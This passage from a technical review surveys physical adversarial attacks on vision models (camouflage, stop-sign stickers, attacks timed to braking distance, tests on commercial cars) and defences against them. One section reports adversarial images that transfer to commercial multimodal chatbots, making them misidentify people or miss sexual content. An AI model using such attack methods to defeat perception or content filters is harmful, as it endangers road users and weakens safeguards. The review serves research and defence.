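The cosine similarity between two detectors' gradients is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. The program starts with the least similar pair of detectors, then repeatedly adds the detector whose highest similarity to any member of the group is lowest. Two detectors of nearly the same design made a poor pair of surrogates. Results improved steadily from two surrogates to four, but a fifth added almost nothing because its gradients resembled those already in the group.

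Fooling dissimilar models often requires opposite changes to the texture. Suppose that, for two texture values, the best direction is $(4,0)$ against one model and $(-1,1)$ against another. Adding them gives $(3,1)$, which sets back the attack on the second model, since $-1\times3+1\times1=-2$. JMOF first replaces the two vectors with the closest pair that are perpendicular and equal in length. With equal weights, their sum points along $(2,3)$, which helps against both models. JMOF does this separately for each 16-by-16 block of the texture, because the best changes for two models may be similar on a car's roof but conflict on its doors. It also gives more weight to models that the camouflage has not yet fooled. Without the division into blocks, the success rate on unseen convolutional networks fell from 82% to 71%.

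The attack counts as a success if the detector's confidence in the car drops below 50%. The table shows how often that happened in a driving simulator and with a 1:18 model car covered in printed film.

| Detectors | Simulator | Model car |
|---|---|---|
| The four surrogates | 76.81% | 65.71% |
| Unseen convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% |
| Unseen transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% |

The camouflage did better on unseen detectors than on the surrogates, showing no sign of the collapse that Huang and colleagues found with a single surrogate. The unseen detectors may simply have been easier to fool. The attack is also untargeted, and untargeted attacks had transferred well since 2016. The tests used research detectors, not the systems in cars on sale. These figures don't show how well joint optimisation would make a classifier mistake a printed object for a specific other object.

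Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the transfer to a penalty that flattens the patterns in a detector's middle layers. Their theory is that different networks share these patterns. Removing the penalty lowered success by 13 points on unseen convolutional networks and 15 on unseen transformers. But it also lowered success on the surrogates by 19 points, so the penalty seems to strengthen the attack generally rather than correct overfitting.

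### CLIP and multimodal chatbots

Many newer systems have no fixed list of labels. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a text, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with any set of descriptions. Multimodal language models receive a picture with a question and reply in text.

Zeybey, Ergezer and Nguyen (2024), in *Gaussian Splatting Under Attack*, attacked CLIP with 3D models of eight objects. They altered 35 photographs of each object and built a Gaussian splatting model from them. From the viewpoints of those photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell from 95.4% on the original models to 12.5%. From new viewpoints it fell from 91.2% to 35.4%, and the right label was still among CLIP's top five 80% of the time. The attack computed each photograph's perturbation separately, without requiring the perturbations to match a single printable surface pattern. The experiment did not test transfer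 to an unseen classifier, because the attack used the gradients of the same CLIP model.

In *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated adversarial 3D objects from text descriptions, but tested them only on their surrogate, ResNet-50. Its accuracy was 2.8% on these objects and 21.5% on ordinary generated objects, so it misclassified most of those too. For multimodal models, they used flat images made with a small CLIP model as the surrogate, and asked which of four vehicles each image showed. The relative success rate was 97.5% on the CLIP surrogate, 22.2% on LLaVA and 35.1% on Qwen2.5-VL.

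Flat images can do much better than that, even against leading commercial models. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) used standard attacks on public CLIP models and found that the results transferred reliably to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make models misidentify people or overlook sexual content, success rates across six models ranged from 22% to 100%. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes an altered picture of a panda that chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described as a dog, but a selected example like this doesn't show how often the attack works.

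These attackers uploaded image files and so controlled every pixel. There appears to be no published test in which someone photographed a printed adversarial object and showed the picture to a general-purpose chatbot. The closest result is BLIP's 32.33%, which came from a much smaller model and renderings on a white background. *Tex3D* (2026) applies adversarial textures to 3D objects to disrupt robot-control models that take images and instructions, but it aims to make the robot fail its task rather than to make a model misname the object. The success with flat images makes it plausible that a printed object could fool a chatbot too. The object would have to work on a different model and after being photographed, and in Huang and colleagues' tests that combination cut the success rate of objects made for ResNet-101 from 89% to 52%.

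## From a wrong label to a wrong action: detectors, vehicles and robots

Nearly every success rate so far measures how often a model gives a wrong output. Before it acts, a car has to find a sign in a wide scene, follow it over many frames and decide whether to brake, so an error in one output can disappear at any of these steps. Researchers have mostly studied this with stop signs, which are flat, easy to print and dangerous to miss.

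### The stop-sign dispute

In 2017, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues fooled road-sign classifiers with stickers and posters on real stop signs. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), resembles EOT but uses photographs of the actual sign. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) restate it in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* as

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda\lVert M\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}(M\delta)+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X}\big[J\big(f(x_i+T_i(M\delta)),\,y_t\big)\big]$$

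The mask $M$ confines the perturbation $\delta$ to chosen parts of the sign, such as two horizontal bars. Each $x_i$ is a photograph of the sign from some distance and angle, and $T_i$ warps the perturbation to fit the sign in that photograph. $J$ is the loss of the classifier $f$ on the target label $y_t$, and NPS is Sharif and colleagues' non-printability score.

The researchers cropped each picture to the sign and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels, so the classifiers never had to find the sign. In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same photographs and videos without cropping, and reported the results in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

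Lu and colleagues argue that close cropping made the original test too easy. A tightly cropped and resized sign looks much the same from 5 metres as from 20, apart from some lost detail, so the test showed little about robustness to distance.

Detectors also place their boxes imprecisely. The usual test accepts a box if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area they cover together. A box of the right size can be off by a third of its width to one side and still pass. The pattern on a sign can therefore appear at many positions within the box, and Lu and colleagues suspected that these shifts would disrupt it.

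They had a more general reason for doubt. If a pattern fools a network over a range of angles and distances, the network's errors must follow the way a sign's appearance changes as the camera moves. They found it odd that a network would handle viewpoint so consistently while getting the label wrong, and thought it simpler to suppose that cropping had removed most of the changes in view. The 3D-printed turtle, from the same month, is evidence against the cropping explanation. It fooled a classifier from many sides, and cropping can't hide which side of a turtle faces the camera.

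The signs may have failed only because they didn't transfer to other models. Evtimov and colleagues had designed them for small road-sign classifiers, and Lu and colleagues tried them on two unrelated models. Testing the signs on a few other classifiers would have shown whether detectors were any harder to fool than an unfamiliar classifier.

### Fooling every box at once

There are good reasons to expect detectors to be harder to fool. YOLO v2 divides a picture into 19 by 19 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, which makes 1,805 boxes. Each box comes with a position, a confidence that it contains an object, and probabilities for 80 kinds of object. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to keep every box below the threshold at which the detector reports one. Eykholt and colleagues therefore minimise the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

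$$J_d=\max_{s,b}\,P(\text{stop sign}\mid \text{cell } s,\ \text{box } b)$$

Once the optimisation has lowered the leading box's score far enough, another box has the highest score, and the next steps lower that one. The sign also moves from cell to cell as the car approaches. Eykholt and colleagues' first perturbations failed when the sign moved from its original position in the picture, so they began placing and rotating it at random during the optimisation. They also switched to a total variation penalty because the earlier patterns were too finely pixelated to work from far away.

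The first stage of Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may contain an object, and the second classifies each region. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, used EOT to attack the classifications of all the proposed regions together. The detector discards surplus regions in a step that gradients can't pass through, so at every iteration they ran the first stage as usual, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and computed gradients only for the second stage. This ignores how changing the sign would change the proposed regions, but it worked well enough.

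### Signs that detectors miss

In December 2017, Lu and colleagues produced a printed sign that the object detector Faster R-CNN often missed. Tiny changes were enough to fool the detector in one photograph, but only a conspicuous pattern worked throughout a video. They printed three signs, stuck them to real ones and filmed them from a passing car. The detector found the most heavily altered sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for a real sign nearby. It found the other two printed signs about as often as real ones.

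The attack's success depended heavily on the background. When the signs were close up in front of trees, the detector found the most heavily altered one in 8 of 18 frames and the real one in all 18. When they were close up against the sky, it found the altered sign in 48 of 51 frames and the real one in 45 of 51, so the attack had no visible effect. Chen and colleagues object that the altered sign had so little contrast with its background that even people would find it hard to see.

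Lu and colleagues rarely succeeded when they confined the pattern to part of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues did better with two rectangular stickers, though a poster covering the whole sign worked best. They optimised the stickers and the poster for YOLO v2, then ran Faster R-CNN on the same videos to test whether the attacks transferred. The videos began 30 feet from the sign and ended when it left the picture. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector failed to find the stop sign.

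| Detector | Alteration | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Indoors, the poster fooled the unseen detector as often as the one it targeted. Outdoors, its success rate on the unseen detector fell by more than half. Eykholt and colleagues don't report how often the detectors missed an unaltered sign, so some of the misses may have nothing to do with the attack. Their version of Faster R-CNN reported only objects scored at 80% confidence or higher, which makes ordinary misses more likely.

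As a control, Chen and colleagues put a real stop sign beside each of three printed ones in a car park and drove towards them at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame. It labelled a printed sign "stop sign" in only one of 1,217 frames, although the researchers had altered only the red area around the white lettering. It usually gave the printed signs no label. A sign designed to be detected as a person got that label in 190 of 405 frames and no label in 214.

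Transfer varied a great deal. Chen and colleagues also tested the signs on seven other detectors, using 15 indoor photographs of each sign. Six of the seven found a stop sign in every photograph of the untargeted version, but two of the seven found a stop sign in only one or two photographs of the "person" version.

These results answered Lu and colleagues' original question by showing that an attacker can print a sign that a detector misses throughout an approach, if the attacker has the detector's gradients and can use a conspicuous pattern. Chen and colleagues point out that a real vehicle probably wouldn't use their off-the-shelf detector, which recognizes objects that a safety system has little reason to detect, such as sports balls.

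### The point where the car has to brake

To make a car run a stop sign, an attack has to keep the sign hidden until the car is too close to stop. After that, the car can't stop in time even if it detects the sign perfectly. A car travelling at speed $v$ and slowing at a rate $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. Under hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph.

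The car's software also has a tracker, which links detections across frames. In Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the tracker accepts an object after four consecutive detections and drops it after six consecutive misses. Suppose the detector finds a sign in 90% of frames, independently in each frame. The chance of four detections in four given frames is 66%, and the chance of six misses in six given frames is one in a million. If the detector finds the sign in only 30% of frames, those chances become 0.8% and 12%. With a tracker, an attack can therefore fail almost every time until it fools the detector in a fairly high share of frames, and then succeed most of the time.

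Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five combinations of attack and detector. They filmed printed stop signs outdoors from 45 metres down to 4 metres and measured how often each detector found them in nine distance bands. They then randomly deleted a simulated car's detections to match these rates. The car had a tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard speed and steering controllers. At 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of the five attacks made it run a stop sign, although the most successful had fooled its detector in an average of 71.2% of frames.

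The 71.2% comes from RP2 on YOLO v2, and the full results make it look much less impressive:

| Distance | Unaltered sign found | Altered sign found |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

Beyond 20 metres, the detector hardly ever found either sign, and those distances make up five of the nine bands in the average. Without those five bands, the average success rate is about 35%. From 10 to 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. The attack helped only within 10 metres, which is too late to make a car run the sign if it is travelling at 25 mph and brakes hard.

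Other attacks reduced detection at greater distances, but not by enough. Under one attack, YOLO v3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake. The tracker had already picked up the sign by then and kept tracking it.

### Designing the attack around the car

Wang, Luo and colleagues then changed how the attacks sampled distance. Earlier attacks had drawn the size of the sign in the picture uniformly from a range. But at a steady speed, a sign looks small for most of the approach and grows quickly near the end. If the sign is $L$ metres wide, the camera has focal length $f$ and the car is $D$ metres away, the sign's size in the image is $s=Lf/D$. With $\eta$ frames per second, the number of frames $F$ for each unit of size is

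$$\left|\frac{dF}{ds}\right|=\frac{\eta Lf}{v\,s^2}$$

A sign 30 pixels wide should therefore get about 11 times as much weight as one 100 pixels wide. The second change left out distances at which the sign is too far away to detect or the car is already too close to stop, so the optimisation doesn't have to make one pattern work at sizes that don't affect the outcome.

Together, these changes made the simulated car run the stop sign in an average of about 72% of tests, up from zero. Wang and colleagues counted only combinations of speed and detector for which the car always stopped at an unaltered sign. The new distribution of sizes alone gave an average of 20%, and the narrower range alone gave 28%. The largest gains came at higher speeds. For one attack on YOLO v5, the rate was 10% at 25 mph, even with an extra total variation penalty, but 80% at 30 mph and 100% at 35 mph. A faster car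 has to start braking farther from the sign, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide.

The same attack's average success on frames rose only from 41.0% to 62.3%. An attacker who targets the right frames can therefore change the outcome completely while raising the average only moderately, so the average alone, whether high or low, is a poor guide to danger.

The older attacks sometimes caused violations or collisions too. Gentler braking begins further from the sign, where the attacks work better. At 35 mph, with Apollo's tracker settings, the original attack on YOLO v5 caused violations in 20% of runs under gentle braking and none under hard braking. With tracker settings from Autoware, another driving system, it caused violations in 50% of runs under gentle braking and again none under hard braking. An older adversarial T-shirt, designed to hide its wearer from a detector, led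 to a collision with the pedestrian in about 47% of simulated runs, compared with 82% for the redesigned version.

All these attacks used the gradients of the car's own detector. Each setting had only ten runs, and the simulation deleted detections independently. On a road, misses tend to cluster because neighbouring frames look alike. A tracker drops an object after several misses in a row, so the simulation may have underestimated the original attacks.

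### Thirty tests on cars that people can buy

An attacker would not normally have the gradients of a commercial car's detector. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how well three published attacks transferred to four car models from 2023 and 2024. The four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but the paper does not say which, to protect the manufacturers.

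The attacks were RP2, SIB (from *Seeing isn't Believing*, 2019) and FTE (from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022). Their code was not public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. They made a version of each attack with YOLO v5 as the surrogate and another with Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. An attack succeeded if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

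The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two. Both of those were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, one using RP2 and the other SIB. That car still recognised every altered speed-limit sign.

Success on research models did not predict which attack would work on the cars. RP2 had the lowest transfer rate in the original papers, at 18.9%, but fooled one of the cars. FTE had the highest, at 89.8%, and had fooled an unidentified commercial car in its original tests, but it failed on all four cars in this study.

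Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all the sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four of them. Different models from one manufacturer may have different cameras or software, and the RP2 and SIB attacks worked on only one of the two models that recognised stop signs.

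### Signs that stay in memory

One possible reason for the failures is that some cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its location. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign for up to a minute. When they drove past the place where the sign had been, three of the four cars still responded as if it were there. An ordinary tracker would usually have dropped the sign within three seconds. Wang and colleagues call this behaviour spatial memorisation, because the car clears the sign from memory after reaching a particular place, however long that takes.

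This makes real signs harder to hide and fake signs easier to plant. Suppose a car has $m$ independent chances to register a sign, and an attack succeeds on each chance with probability $f$. Then

$$P(\text{real sign stays hidden})=f^m,\qquad P(\text{fake sign registers})=1-(1-f)^m$$

If a detector has ten independent chances to detect a sign during each approach, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time keeps it hidden throughout only 35% of approaches, since $0.9^{10}\approx0.35$. A single detection makes that attack fail. A single detection is also enough for a fake sign to succeed, so one that the detector reports only 10% of the time still succeeds in 65% of approaches.

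The number of chances is $m=d/vt$, where $d$ is the distance over which the detector can find the sign, $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the time it needs to store the sign. Wang and colleagues also let $f$ vary with distance, then recalculated the success of earlier attacks from their own outdoor measurements. When SIB had the detector's gradients, it hid a stop sign in 87.1% of frames but only an estimated 45.1% of approaches. The fake-sign attack from the same paper worked on about a third as many frames, but on an estimated 87.6% of approaches. Against unseen detectors, the three hiding attacks worked on an average of 39.1% of frames and an estimated 12.6% of approaches.

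Fake signs may therefore deserve more attention than they have received. Eykholt and colleagues put several copies of a patterned sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, and YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They considered this result preliminary, with "highly variable success rates". Even at the 25% rate, a detector with ten independent chances would report a stop sign at least once 94% of the time, which could make a car brake for no reason. This is only a calculation, because Wang and colleagues' tests on the four cars did not include fake signs.

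Assuming independence exaggerates the contrast. The sign and the lighting change little as a vehicle approaches, so a detector that misses the sign at one moment will probably miss it at the next. This makes hiding a sign easier and planting a fake one harder than the formula implies.

Memorisation can't explain all the failures, either. One of the two cars that recognised stop signs did not store them, and it still displayed the sign in all 18 attacked runs. The car that RP2 and SIB fooled did store signs. In most cases, the attack may have failed to transfer to the car's detector.

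The low speed probably also made hiding attacks look less effective. The cars started about 50 metres from the sign, which takes 22 seconds to cover at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph. If a car had one chance per second to store the sign, and an attack blocked each chance 90% of the time, the sign would stay hidden throughout 9% of the slow approaches and about two-thirds of the fast ones. Some of the signs that failed on the car park roof might therefore succeed on a road, and the two attacks that worked must have hidden the sign at almost every moment of the slow approach.

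### A car that misread speed limits

An earlier test had a much higher success rate. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed-limit signs so that a car would read a different number. They had no access to the car's software, so they optimised the signs with EOT on their own classifier, trained on German road signs. They kept the alterations grey so that the changes might pass for wear or sun damage. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h, and those that worked did so on almost every lap.

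The 40% applies only to signs that had passed a demanding selection. Morgulis and colleagues displayed about 1,500 designs on a television, photographed the screen from various distances and angles, and gave the pictures to a second classifier. About 100 designs fooled it in more than 90% of the views in which it read the original sign correctly. They then chose the final signs by hand. They had expected fewer than 5% of unselected designs to transfer to a car. The 40% is therefore a poor estimate of how often such attacks transfer in general, but an attacker could make the same selection and needs only one sign that works.

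Morgulis and colleagues also counted successes differently from Wang, Xie and colleagues. They recorded a failure if the car ignored an altered sign, which the later study would have counted as a success. They did record a success when a sign unexpectedly froze the car's sign-recognition system for about a minute, as some did. Their results don't contradict the 28 failures, because making a car misread the number on a sign is a different task from hiding the sign. Memory might not protect a car from a misread number, and could even preserve the error if the first reading takes priority over later ones. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

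Both studies recorded what the sign-recognition system reported, but not whether the car braked or changed speed. Morgulis and colleagues mention one case in which a real vehicle acted on a false image, when researchers at Tencent's Keen Security Lab started a Tesla's automatic wipers by showing noise on a screen in front of the car.

### Measuring one patch from many positions

Testing real cars is slow, and each drive covers only one path. AdvScene, the system that Yuan and Zhang used to compare kinds of EOT, can test a finished patch from many more positions. It renders 2,457 views of each reconstructed scene, varying nine camera settings, including distance, angle and zoom. The conditions in which the patch works are its "operational envelope". For hiding attacks, Yuan and Zhang subtract the rate at which the detector misses the object without a patch from the attack's success rate. This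 prevents the kind of inflation behind the 71.2% figure for RP2.

For the seven objects with printed patches, the overall success rate in the renderings was within one percentage point of the rate in the photographs. The agreement was much worse at longer distances. From three metres or more, nearly face on, the attacks succeeded in 42.17% of the renderings but 24.70% of the photographs. At a steeper angle, the figures were 34.79% and 20.24%.

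Yuan and Zhang also tried to hide traffic signs with AdvScene in 28 driving scenes recorded by Waymo, a robotaxi company. As the view moved away from the one used to design the patch, the attack weakened faster than in single-object scenes. It also weakened more in some directions than in others, because a car passes a roadside sign on only one side. YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, failed under different conditions in the same scenes, so a patch that hides a sign from both detectors in one frame may hide it from only one a few metres later.

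These results are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting what will happen on a road. Compared with the printed tests, AdvScene overestimates success at distances of more than three metres. Most signs in driving scenes are presumably farther away than that, and a car at 25 to 35 mph has to start braking at 10 to 20 metres. Yuan and Zhang tested flat patches on detectors, without a tracker or a complete driving system. Nobody has yet used the method to measure a solid object like the turtle.

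### When the robot moves towards the object

An attack on a robot arm can succeed by causing a wrong movement instead of a wrong label. Lee and colleagues, for example, designed a textured bottle to attract a simulated arm. Road-sign attacks often weaken as the car gets closer, so the detector may recover. The bottle's texture had to keep working at close range, because the arm's own error moved the camera toward the bottle.

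## Defences against adversarial objects

Most defences exploit something an attack depends on. An ordinary adversarial image needs nearly exact pixel values, a patch has a conspicuous pattern in one place, and many printed attacks work only from certain angles. The 3D-printed turtle is harder to defend against, because its pattern was optimised over many views and covers its whole surface.

### Randomly transforming the input

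A slight rotation or zoom can stop an ordinary adversarial image from fooling a classifier, so the classifier could randomly rotate or zoom every image before labelling it. The attacker can't predict which change it will make, so fitting a perturbation to one pixel grid no longer works.

But the attacker only needs to know the range of possible changes. If $t$ is a random camera view and $s$ is the defence's random change to the image, the attacker solves

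$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,s}\big[\log P(y_t\mid s(t(x')))\big]$$

Attacking a defence that randomly transforms the image is expectation over transformation (EOT) with one more source of randomness. The 3D-printed turtle's optimisation already included every orientation and a doubling or halving of the brightness, so a defence that slightly rescales the image would probably do little against it.

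*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used EOT and related methods to attack nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. All nine had been presented as able to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are missing, wrong or random, so standard attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

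One of the six defences resizes a 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and places it at random in a 331-pixel frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. When its designers attacked it using a small fixed set of these, the classifier still labelled 32.8% of the images correctly. They dismissed an attack on more combinations as computationally impossible. EOT doesn't have to try them all, because it draws a fresh sample at each step. It cut accuracy to zero without changing any pixel value by more than about 8 brightness levels, and the classifier gave every image its target label in ten runs out of ten. The designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed set, much as the cat picture did to five fixed zoom levels.

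Another group of defences included JPEG compression and a method that rebuilds the image from small pieces of clean photographs. These steps have no useful gradient, so Athalye and colleagues used a straight-through estimator, as Xu and colleagues later did with a printer and camera. The best defence in the group had kept accuracy above 60% against its designers' attacks, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that accuracy to zero.

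All these attacks altered image files, so they provide only indirect evidence about printed objects. Random changes may still force an attacker to use a larger, more visible perturbation, as a wider transformation distribution generally does. But the defender can't keep widening the range of changes, because the classifier also has to recognise ordinary objects after the same changes.

### Training on attacks

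Adversarial training puts attacks into the training data. With $\theta$ for the network's weights, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

For each training image, the program searches for the perturbation within the allowed limit that most increases the current network's error, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Both of the ICLR defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients used this method. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels. An ordinary network scores 95% on the same images without an attack.

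Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2020) found that training against small pixel changes gave little protection from three physical attacks: spectacle frames, stickers on stop signs and adversarial patches. A linear example may explain why. Suppose one network adds up ten inputs with a weight of 1 each, while another gives one input a weight of 10 and ignores the rest. Changing every input by 0.03 shifts either total by at most 0.3, so training against such changes doesn't favour either network. But changing a single input by 1 shifts the total by 1 in the first network and by up to 10 in the second. A sticker changes a few pixels a lot, so it can greatly alter the output of a network that relies heavily on those pixels.

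One defence trains networks against an attacker who can cover a small rectangle of the image with any pattern. Optimising a pattern for every possible position would take too long, so the program chooses the position first. It either slides a plain grey rectangle across the image and keeps the position with the highest loss, or uses the gradient to shortlist a few positions and tries only those. It then optimises the colours inside the rectangle and trains the network on the resulting image. Networks trained this way were highly robust to the three physical attacks tested.

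Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this method, which they call DOA (Defense against Occlusion Attacks), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*. It worked well on rendered objects with patches, but on face recognition, white-box attackers still succeeded in 90% to 97% of impersonation attempts. They tested DOA as a competitor to their own defence, so another implementation might do better on faces.

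Training on images partly covered by rectangles teaches a network to rely on the uncovered part of an object. A fully recoloured turtle has no uncovered part, so success against stickers is weak evidence that this training would work against the turtle.

### Finding and masking the pattern

A patch usually looks unlike its surroundings, so a defence can try to locate it and cover it before the detector receives the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against patches that hide people, using 13 attacks and 11 detectors. The attacks used the detectors' gradients to make the patches but, in the main test, were not designed to evade the defences. The table gives five of the defences' average precision for people, where higher is better. The worst case is the lowest score for any combination of attack and detector.

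| Defence | What it does | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30.7% | |
| NutNet | Finds unusual regions with a generative model | 76.5% | 55.8% |
| PAD | Divides the image into segments and looks for ones that don't belong | 76.1% | 41.0% |
| NAPGuard | Runs a detector trained to find patches | 75.9% | 46.9% |
| LGS | Smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply | 71.6% | 29.6% |
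| SAC | Outlines patches with a trained segmentation network | 60.9% | 20.6% |

The best three defences perform almost equally well on average, but PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, yet NutNet stopped the most attacks with only average accuracy at locating them. A mask can apparently disrupt a patch even when it is rather inaccurate, so accuracy in finding patches is a poor substitute for measuring whether the detector finds the person.

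Zheng and colleagues also photographed 30 types of patch with a phone from 3, 6 and 9 metres, in five levels of light and from angles of up to 90 degrees. The attacks weakened with distance, and the detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85%. The defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of straight ahead. Defences that had done well on image files generally did well here too, but PAD fell behind many of the others. It found the patches but also mistook people for patches and masked them, which hid the people from the detector, as the attacker wanted. There were only 540 frames, or 18 for each type of patch, so the comparison is rough for any one distance and angle.

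Patches that look like natural pictures are harder to find. NAPGuard raised average precision by 42.6 points against one conspicuous type of patch, but by only 7.8 and 2.8 points against two natural-looking types. This is partly because the natural-looking patches did less harm to begin with, leaving average precision above 70% with no defence. But PAD gained 13.4 points against the type on which NAPGuard gained 2.8, so there was still room for improvement.

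How well these defences work also depends on which patches were available to their designers. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained systems to detect whether an image contained a patch, using one patch design at a time. The best system was about 99% accurate on new images with the same design. On nine other designs, the best accuracy was 80% on one set of images and 77% on another. Kumar and Agarwal warn that the 99% can give "a false sense of security".

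More varied training data helps some defences more than others. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their own large collection of patches and tested them on patches from outside it. Against one of these outside patches, SAC's score rose from 4.2% to 71.3%, while Adyolo's rose only from 18.3% to 22.4%.

A certified defence has a proof that no attack of a specified kind can succeed. Chiang (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, introduced the first one for patches after finding that white-box attackers could easily break earlier defences. ObjectSeeker, a later method for detectors, covers different parts of the image in turn and runs the detector each time, so that at least one run leaves the patch out. In Zheng and colleagues' test with a single patch, it scored about 70%, compared with about 87% for NutNet. NutNet's score is for one known attack, while ObjectSeeker's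 proof also applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet, so the higher score doesn't make NutNet safer. The proof requires a limit on the number and size of the patches, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of patches.

Masking depends on the object still being recognisable without the pattern. If the pattern covers the whole turtle, a perfect mask removes the turtle as well. The defence could then at most warn that something in the scene looks suspicious.

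### Looking again

A robot that is unsure about an object can move its camera and look from somewhere else. Yang and colleagues' defence, REIN-EAD, learns where to look. One network combines each new image with a running summary of the earlier ones and outputs a label. A second network uses the summary to choose the next camera angle. During training, it earns a reward after each view of

$$r_t=L_{t-1}-\gamma L_t$$

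where $L_t$ is the loss after view $t$ and $\gamma$ is 0.95. A view that brings the answer much closer to the right label therefore earns a high reward. In use there is no right label to check against, so the system has to rely on what it has learned about which views help.

Yang and colleagues tested this on renderings of 1,192 scanned objects in 176 categories. Each object had an untargeted adversarial patch on its surface, covering 20% of its bounding box as seen from the front. In the table, the middle column of success rates is for an attack averaged over camera positions, and the last is for one that also takes the defence into account. PatchZero finds patches and blanks them out.

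| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Success of attack averaged over views | Success of attack adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 96.2% | 100% |
| LGS | 85.9% | 64.6% | 93.5% |
| DIFFender | 80.2% | 61.4% | 45.1% |
| PAD | 87.2% | 29.5% | 90.5% |
| PatchZero | 88.0% | 7.5% | 80.7% |
| DOA | 87.3% | 7.3% | 59.8% |
| REIN-EAD | 88.9% | 4.3% | 29.0% |

REIN-EAD did best against both attacks and lost no accuracy on ordinary objects. Some of its success against the attacks may come from getting the patch out of view, because the camera in these object tests could move up to 90 degrees to either side and directly overhead, where a patch on the front looks narrow or disappears. In their face-recognition tests, Yang and colleagues limited the camera to about 20 degrees either way so that it couldn't find an angle that hid the patch.

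The face tests are better evidence that choosing and combining views helps. When the camera moved at random, a patch designed for a single view succeeded 4% of the time, but one designed to work across viewpoints succeeded 77% of the time. REIN-EAD reduced that 77% to 7%. However, the cross-viewpoint patch was optimised only for angles of up to 15 degrees, so the camera could move slightly beyond that range.

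This defence relies on finding a view that reveals an object's true class, and an object built to be adversarial from all sides removes such views. A system that gathered more views of the turtle would mostly collect more evidence for "rifle", as a majority vote over video frames would. REIN-EAD might learn to detect that the less common labels disagree, or to discount such textures if its training included them, but Yang and colleagues tested only patches that left most of the object unaltered. In one of their failed cases, a patch hid the face of a green doll and the system kept labelling the doll "broccoli" as the camera moved, which suggests that an attacker may not need to cover the whole object.

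All these tests took place in simulation, where moving a camera takes no time or effort. A robot arm can often look at an object from another side, but a car has to decide whether to brake for a stop sign using only the views it gets as it approaches.

### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows how the finished defence works. PatchZero looks nearly as good as REIN-EAD except in the last column of the table.

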